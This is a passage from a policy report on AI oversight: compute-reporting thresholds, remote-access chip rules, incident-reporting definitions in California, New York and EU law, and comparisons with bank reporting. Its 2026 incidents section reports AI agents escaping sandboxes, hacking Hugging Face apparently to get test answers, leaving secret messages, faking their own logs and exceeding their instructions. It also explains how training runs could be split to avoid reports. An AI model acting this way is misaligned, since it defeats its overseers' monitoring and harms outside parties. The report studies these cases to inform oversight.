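The rule that rescinded it deals with remote access, the gap that Egan and Heim had described. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that those controls did not cover providing cloud computing. Companies in other countries could therefore buy advanced chips and rent them to Chinese customers. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of doing so.

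The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It controls the chips by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, so part of Egan and Heim's scheme is now law for one class of customer.

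"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP measures the chips' capacity, not the work they have done. An Nvidia H100, a common chip in 2023, rates about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed above, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

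A capacity threshold is easier to apply than one based on operations, because the provider can read a customer's capacity from the contract before the customer has used any of it. The provider does not have to estimate useful operations or choose a period over which to count them. But a capacity threshold covers many customers who are not training large models. Someone still has to find out what customers use their chips for, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

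The rule also creates a regular report. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt on condition of monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An agency could use these reports to map where the chips are, but not to learn what anyone is training.

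Congress has considered giving BIS more direct powers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would allow controls on remote access where the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on its version by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, which could leave some ways of renting chips outside the law.

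A separate bill is closer to the bank model. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a proposal from June that would let cloud providers report to Commerce when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. Unlike banks, providers would not be required to report their suspicions, so one that wanted to keep a paying customer could say nothing.

### Splitting one run among ten providers

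Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips from each of ten providers for its 29-day run, and the law requires providers to report any customer that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | All chips from one provider | Each of ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 6.9 million |
| Compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 10% |
| Egan and Heim's warnings | Both | Neither |
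| Bill at $2 per chip-hour | $139 million | $14 million |
| Report | Yes | No |

If a developer splits a training run across ten providers, each provider sees a large customer that pays its bills, and none can see the other nine. Splitting it across two would be enough to keep each provider's share below the reporting threshold, and three would keep it below the first warning. This doesn't avoid a duty placed on the developer, like Europe's, because the developer must count all the compute used to train the model, wherever the training took place. However, that duty relies on the developer to count honestly.

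Bank customers began structuring their cash deposits for the same reason, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. (Egan and Heim date the offence to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which widened an existing one.) The best-known case is that of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000. When the casino explained that it would have to report a large cash payment, Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still show that the person meant to avoid a report.

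The structuring offence also caught people who had earned their money legally. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money, and found that the money came from a legal source in 91% of them. Some small businesses deposit cash in modest amounts for ordinary reasons, which can look like an attempt to avoid a report.

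A developer can also have ordinary reasons to use several providers. One provider may not have 100,000 chips free, or the developer may not want to depend on a single provider. An offence that required proof of intent would therefore be hard to prove unless a document or a witness revealed the developer's purpose.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit. Chips working on the same run must exchange results constantly, and connections between data centres are slower than those inside one. Egan and Heim rely partly on this difficulty, noting that developers prefer one large connected cluster. But some large developers already train across several of their own data centres, and the work also divides naturally into stages. A developer could do the initial training with one provider, continue it with a second and produce training data on chips from a third. It could also use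 several shell companies to buy compute from a single provider.

The November rule partly addresses this problem without relying on intent. It adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. This stops one operator from dividing a customer's chips among its sites. It is less clear whether the rule would cover ten unrelated providers that each run one part of a job.

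Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customer lists. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law may restrict this cooperation between rivals, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a legal exemption.

A simpler remedy is for providers to report at a much lower level than the one the agency cares about, and for the agency to add up each customer's compute across providers. With a provider threshold of 10²⁴, all ten providers in the example would file, and a developer would need more than a hundred providers to stay hidden. The agency would still have to recognise when customers with different names were the same company, so the identity checks are still needed. It would also receive reports on many customers of no interest, though far fewer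 than the hundreds of millions of transfers that AUSTRAC handles.

### Models that a threshold would miss

A compute threshold can lose its meaning in a few years, faster than inflation erodes a dollar threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, below even the European threshold.

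Developers keep spending more to train larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. It also misses more models with abilities that once seemed to justify a report. Lowering the threshold would catch those models but further increase the total number covered. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

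One problem is that initial training accounts for less of a model's ability than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied afterwards, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A law can include this compute in the total, as SB 53 does, but a provider would have difficulty recognising it because most of the work consists of generating attempts, which looks from outside much like answering users' questions.

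Another technique lets a finished model use more compute on each answer. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. This compute cannot count toward a training threshold, because it does not change the model. The developer's notification would be the same even if one customer used a thousand times as much compute per question as another. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover the use of finished models, but they suggest that governments might want to oversee it later.

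A provider-based scheme also misses developers that own their chips. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable to make these companies monitor their own use and keep records, but expected this to need additional legal authority. Biden's order covered them by requiring reports from developers and from owners of clusters, whether or not anyone rented the chips. The agency could then compare a developer's account of its training with the size of its cluster. If a company reported one run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year on a cluster that could finish it in three days, the agency would at least know to ask how the cluster was used for the rest of the year.

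Encryption only partly limits what a cloud provider can report. Some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents the provider from reading a customer's data even during processing. The provider still knows how many chips it supplied, of what type and for how long, because it bills for them, and it knows how it connected them. It cannot look inside to confirm what the chips are doing, but the normal privacy terms of cloud contracts already rule that out in most cases. Egan and Heim hoped for techniques that would let a customer prove what a run consisted of without disclosing its data or code, but left them for further research.

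### How many reports, and what they would contain

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that the total would reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Spread evenly over the intervening years, that is roughly 20 to 80 new models a year above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and 12 to 40 above 10²⁶. Growth since the forecast may have been faster. The figures also leave out runs that developers abandoned or never disclosed, which an agency would particularly want to know about.

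Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold at a tenth of that run would cover about 15 models a year, and the number would stay fairly steady, which suits an agency with a small staff. But because the threshold rises with the largest run, a model with dangerous abilities could go unreported just because another developer had trained a larger one.

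The 15 companies that Commerce had in mind would file 60 quarterly reports a year. The number of provider reports at a 10²⁴ threshold is harder to estimate, because renting $1.4 million of chips is an ordinary expense for a technology company. Hundreds or a few thousand a year seems plausible, and most would concern customers running models rather than training them.

Even the highest of these figures is far smaller than the number of cash reports that FinCEN receives. An AI agency could read every developer's report and call the company with questions, so it would have little use for software that searches for patterns. But a missing report would matter more, because FinCEN still has millions of others to work with when one bank fails to report a deposit, while an AI agency that doesn't hear from one of 15 developers may not know about the most important model.

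Besides the developer and location, a report could give the number of chips and the run's expected end date. It could also include test results, as Biden's order required, but getting those requires testing the model. The compute figure alone gives only a rough idea of how capable the model may be.

The compute figure is most useful before there is a model to test, so the reporting deadline matters. A 29-day run can start and finish between two quarterly reports, and a provider that waited for the total to reach 10²⁶ would report it on its last day. Commerce addressed this by proposing to ask about plans for the next six months. The European duty can begin before the run, once the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold.

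## Defining the events developers must report

An agency can learn from a report on compute that someone is training a large model, but not that a thief has copied the model or that the model has escaped its test environment. To learn about them, the agency needs a law that defines which events developers must report. Lawmakers can base the definition on harm, on a list of events or on suspicion.

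Suppose an intruder copies a model's *weights*, the parameters that anyone with enough chips needs to run the model elsewhere. Under a *harm trigger*, the developer reports only after someone has used the copy to hurt people or destroy property. Under a *named-event trigger*, the law lists theft of weights as a reportable event, so the developer reports once it knows about the copy, whatever the thief does next. Under a *suspicion trigger*, the developer reports when it has reasonable grounds to think something dangerous is happening, which could be as early as when an engineer notices a huge, unexplained transfer of data out of the company.

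Banks report suspicions and named events, such as large cash deposits and crimes by their own staff. Requiring reports only after harm would make little sense for banks, because they would have to wait until, for example, a transfer had paid for a bombing. The AI laws nevertheless rely mainly on harm to trigger reports. Deaths and damage are easy to describe in a statute and hard for a company to deny, but the report arrives too late to prevent them. A list of named events allows earlier reports but misses events its drafters didn't foresee. A requirement to report suspicions can cover unforeseen events, but it depends on the judgement of a company that is reporting on itself and may prefer to find nothing suspicious.

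### California's four categories

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, counts any of the following as a critical safety incident:

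1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

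A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. On the most natural reading, if a model launched a cyberattack by itself and caused $900 million of damage but no injuries, the event would not fall in the second category.

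The first category was once wider. Draft bills in California and New York would have required a report when an unauthorised person gained access to a model's weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final California law, SB 53, adds the condition that someone is hurt. Under it, if a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would have no duty to tell the state until the theft led to an injury, and by then the developer might be unable to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

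Only the fourth category can apply without any harm. The event it covers is deception of the developer, but someone must also judge whether the deception shows a "materially increased" risk, so in practice it works much like a suspicion trigger.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Three of the four categories require harm to have happened already, so the shorter deadline matters mainly when the danger is continuing or a model has deceived its developer. The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before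 finishing its investigation. Members of the public can report incidents too.

California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but the Office and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Unlike bank secrecy, this confidentiality protects the company that filed the report. The reporting section gives that company no immunity from lawsuits over the event.

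From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the reports, anonymized and combined. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company an entry concerns, so the Office may have to leave out a lot of detail. But even a count of the reports would be useful. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

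Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the Attorney General, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter because developers use powerful models in their own work before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. The summaries most resemble the annual compliance reports that Australian firms send AUSTRAC. Officials learn from them how the developer views the risk, which may not reflect what the model has been doing.

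### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They use essentially California's definition but allow only 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The European Union's duty is in Article 55 of its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. (A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.)

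| Rule | In force | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Four categories, three of them requiring harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A "serious incident", defined by harm | "Without undue delay" |
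| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |

Europe's definition requires much less harm than California's second category. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
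- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to require a report, even if the model caused it only indirectly. But the wording is vague, so a developer has to decide for itself how much property damage is "serious" and how many steps may separate a model's output from an injury.

The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills some of the gaps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code's deadlines, like California's, depend on severity. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code counts copying a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach. A developer that signed the code would therefore report the theft described above within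 five days, even though SB 53 would not require it to report the theft to California.

The European Commission has also published a reporting template for these models and says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

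### Releasing a model as a reportable event

A release is the easiest event to define, because the date is public and nobody has to judge whether anything went wrong. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report includes basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

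The developer publishes this report on its own website instead of filing it with the state, so outsiders can check it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards that its own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's allegation in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Both allegations come from one small group, which could make them by comparing a release with the published documents. Nobody outside the state government can do this with a confidential incident report.

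California's release duty does not apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. It also does not apply when a developer gives a model to an outside group mainly for testing before release, because the law does not count that as deployment.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Early access lets officials test a model themselves, which is more useful than reading a summary of the developer's own tests. But developers can refuse access under a voluntary framework, and the framework does not cover events during training.

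### Events of 2026 under these definitions

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off and no direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

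Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute excludes tests only in its fourth category, and only those designed to make the model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it partly explains Snow's conclusion by saying that the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

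The models may also have done what the fourth category describes. Mission Local reports that the agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Its report draws on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The behavior looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring, so whether OpenAI had to report it seems to depend on whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase is not defined further, so the law's wording would support either the state's answer or the opposite one.

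If the fourth category applied, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. A 15-day deadline counted from then would have passed by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Counting from July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its test, would put the deadline around the start of August.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether the Act required a report, because the hack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

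Other events that became public in 2026 were less damaging:

- An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox.
- Another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model.
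- An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them.
- An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) is the source of the two Anthropic cases and also describes the federal government's response. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it chose an official to design the disclosure process. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed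 and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent into the behaviour.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | State says no; fourth category arguable | Disputed, though OpenAI notified the AI Office | Yes |
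| Australian portal | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Post to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | Probably |

The New York and Illinois laws would probably require reports of the same events as SB 53, but with less time to file. Whether EU law required a report about the Australian portal is unclear for the same reason as with Hugging Face, and OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. The federal definition covers the events much better because it depends on whether the agent went beyond its limits rather than how much damage it did, but the guidance is voluntary and came out after all of the events had happened.

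The false tip also shows that a short deadline can achieve little by itself. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and a 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part. A law could address this by requiring developers to review their agents' logs within a set time. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not say what evidence a developer must keep. This omission is serious if agents can fake their own logs. The federal guidance recommends records that are hard to tamper with.

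### What other industries require

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It does not cover finance, so its findings are separate evidence from the record of bank reporting.

The study used earlier articles to identify safety-critical industries with robust reporting regimes. It then picked reporting systems within each industry and classified them by seven features, including who reports, whether the law requires them to, and what the recipient does afterwards. This is a sensible way to gather design ideas, but it cannot show how often such systems fail, because the study looked for industries where reporting was already well established.

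#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that required reports only of major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those incidents. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. But California's government counted dozens of recent cases in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and none clearly required a report under the state's law.

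Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and Wei and Heim found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. The October federal guidance includes near misses, which it defines as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. It offers channels for sharing near-miss reports with the three agencies.

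#### Compulsory and voluntary channels

Compulsory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as aircraft accidents and hospital deaths. It can provide most of a regulator's information. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to file them. Compulsory reporting may also change behaviour. A study of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average.

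The same study shows that a badly drawn exemption can weaken reporting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's exemption for tests carries a similar danger, because developers run tests all the time and could describe almost any misbehaviour before release as part of one.

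The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1975. In return, the aviation regulator gives up the power to use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. A similar system for railways, modelled on the aviation one, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as readily as aviation did, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also note that labour unions, which help run some of the other aviation programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. These are good reasons to expect participation closer to that of the railways, and so not to depend on a voluntary channel for the most serious events.

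#### Regulators as recipients

Regulators usually run the compulsory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory power run many of those intended for learning. NASA collects the aviation reports because it has no authority over airlines. Wei and Heim found few systems used for both punishment and learning, since people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They add that a regulator may not want to receive reports that make its own work look bad.

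AUSTRAC and FinCEN receive millions of suspicion reports even though they are also regulators. But banks must file these reports and seldom have to confess anything in them, whereas an AI developer usually would. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the penalties. This partial separation may not reassure developers much, because the law allows either office to pass the reports on.

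### The case for wider triggers

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face hack is its main example. Investigators learned a lot from the hack about how such failures happen, but only because OpenAI chose to give them access, within limits it set. Another developer could keep a similar incident secret, and the rest of the industry could then repeat it.

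OpenAI has also asked for a wider law, though it had opposed California's earlier attempts. In August it proposed that SB 53 should cover models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The current text might exclude a model partway through its training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough compute. However, OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack, but probably not the visa applications, the false tip or the theft of a model's weights. The proposal deserves some caution because it covers OpenAI's own best-known incident and few other kinds.

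Two further proposals came in November. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, because SB 53 exists partly to produce evidence for later laws and a trigger that almost nothing meets will not produce much. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The changes need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

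Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, would also widen the range of models covered. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 only encourages reports about models below its compute threshold. Extending the reporting duty to them would be hard, because anyone can download such a model and its developer may never learn what users did with it. For these models, reports from victims or from companies that run agents would probably be more useful.

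### The case for narrow triggers

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. Wei and Heim warn that if a reporting threshold is set too low, an agency can receive so many reports of little value that it may miss the serious ones.

Testing poses a harder problem for a wide definition, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find it. In April, for example, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system, and it succeeded, according to KQED. If every such escape required a report, the developers that tested hardest would have the worst records and could improve them by testing less. This justifies some exemption for tests, but not one that covers everything a model does during them. Mythos, for instance, exceeded its instructions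 by finding a way to the wider internet. A law could exempt behaviour the test called for and still require a report when the model goes beyond the limits of the test, as the federal definition roughly does.

Fear of lawsuits may also make reports less candid. Hoefer notes that a full report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A wider trigger would require developers to write down and hand over more of this material, and their lawyers may respond by making each report as uninformative as the law allows. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and openly.

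AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues more generally that lawmakers should begin by making developers disclose information, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A detailed list of events could go out of date, but the harm triggers in SB 53 had a similar problem within a year because they did not clearly cover the incidents that happened.

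A legislature could limit the compulsory list to a few events that are serious even when nobody gets hurt: someone copies a frontier model's weights, a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, or a model disables or falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it. Developers could report other near misses voluntarily to a body that cannot punish anyone. Officials would need to revise the compulsory list often. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident".

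## Measuring how many reports prove useful

Before deciding how broad to make a reporting duty, a legislature would want to know the likely precision of the reports, meaning the share that concern a real problem. Banks have filed suspicion reports for decades, but published estimates of the share that produce no useful result range from about half to more than 99%, mainly because they are based on counts of different things.

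### Volume, growth and concentration

The table shows the latest yearly counts of suspicion reports in five countries. The American figures come from FinCEN, the Australian from AUSTRAC, the British from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, the German from PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, and the Swiss from the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of MROS, the country's FIU. The last column divides each count by the national population.

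| Country | Year | Suspicion reports | Change on previous year | Reports per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To September 2025 | 4.8 million | About +2% | 14 |
| United Kingdom | To March 2025 | 866,616 | −0.6% | 13 |
| Australia | To June 2025 | 452,951 | +19% | 16 |
| Germany | 2025 | 374,693 | +41% | 4 |
| Switzerland | 2025 | 21,087 | +39% | 2 |

American firms file about six times as many reports per resident as Swiss firms do, although Switzerland is a major financial centre. The countries' rules and habits probably explain more of this gap than their crime rates do.

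Even the count depends on definitions. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives an American total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8%. That year shares nine months with FinCEN's fiscal year, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference of 700,000 between the two totals. The two series probably count reports differently. In Germany, about 16% of the reports were supplementary, so there were fewer new suspicions than reports.

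The number of reports in Britain has gradually fallen from a peak of about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. The number in Australia is likely to keep growing, because AUSTRAC expects more reports from the businesses that came under the law in July 2026.

Firms in the United States and Australia file about four and a half cash reports for every suspicion report, but the number of cash reports is growing more slowly. American financial institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025, 4% more than three years earlier. Australian firms filed 2.04 million in 2024–25, up 6% in a year.

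Banks file most reports of suspicious activity. They file 91% in Switzerland and, if electronic payment firms are included, about 86% in the United Kingdom. In the United States, banks, savings associations and credit unions file 53%, because money transfer firms, casinos and others also file many. British accountants and lawyers together file about 1%.

A few large firms can file a large share of suspicion reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They filed over 640,000 suspicion reports in 2017, close to a third of the roughly two million filed by all American firms. AUSTRAC (2025) says that in some Australian sectors a few firms file the vast majority of reports and many others have never filed one. In wealth management, an extreme case, AUSTRAC found that 98% of firms filed no suspicion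 report in 2025 and that three firms filed more than two-thirds of the sector's total, according to MLex's *Australia flags low suspicious transaction reporting in wealth sector* (2026).

Any national average for usefulness therefore largely measures a few firms' practices. If one large bank changes its software, the average can move even if nothing changes at other firms.

### Four stages at which a report can fail

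Nobody investigates most of the customers named in suspicion reports, so nobody knows how many were criminals. This makes false positives harder to count than in medicine, where doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease a test indicated. Researchers instead look at what happened to the reports, which they can do at four stages.

A bank's software may flag a payment that staff then dismiss. This false alarm takes some staff time but never reaches the government. If the bank does file a report, it may sit in the database unopened. If an investigator opens it, the report may lead to nothing, and if it leads to an investigation, that may end without a charge.

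The later stages are less reliable tests of whether the bank was right. The agency may have been too busy to open a report that describes a real crime. An investigation may end without a charge because the suspect lives abroad or the prosecutor had more serious cases. Legally, a bank that had reasonable grounds for suspicion was right to report even if the customer was innocent.

The Bank Policy Institute's survey covers the first stage and part of the third. The 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about four suspicion reports for every 100 alerts. Institutions that tracked contact from law enforcement said a median of about 4% of their suspicion reports led to a follow-up inquiry. At these rates, 1,000 alerts would lead to about 40 reports and one or two inquiries.

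The 4% follow-up rate probably understates how many reports investigators use. They can read a report and act on it without contacting the bank, and often have good reason not to reveal their interest. Only some of the 19 institutions tracked inquiries, and the group that published the survey wants lighter reporting duties. This doubt applies less to the alert figures because the banks themselves decided which alerts to dismiss.

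The next table sets these figures beside the other main measurements, which the following pages describe.

| What counts as a false positive | Where and when | Share counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| An alert the bank dismisses | 19 American institutions, 2017 | About 96% of alerts |
| A report that brings no inquiry to the bank | Some of the same institutions | About 96% of suspicion reports |
| A report that no police agency opens | United States, 2014–2023 | About 95% of cash reports |
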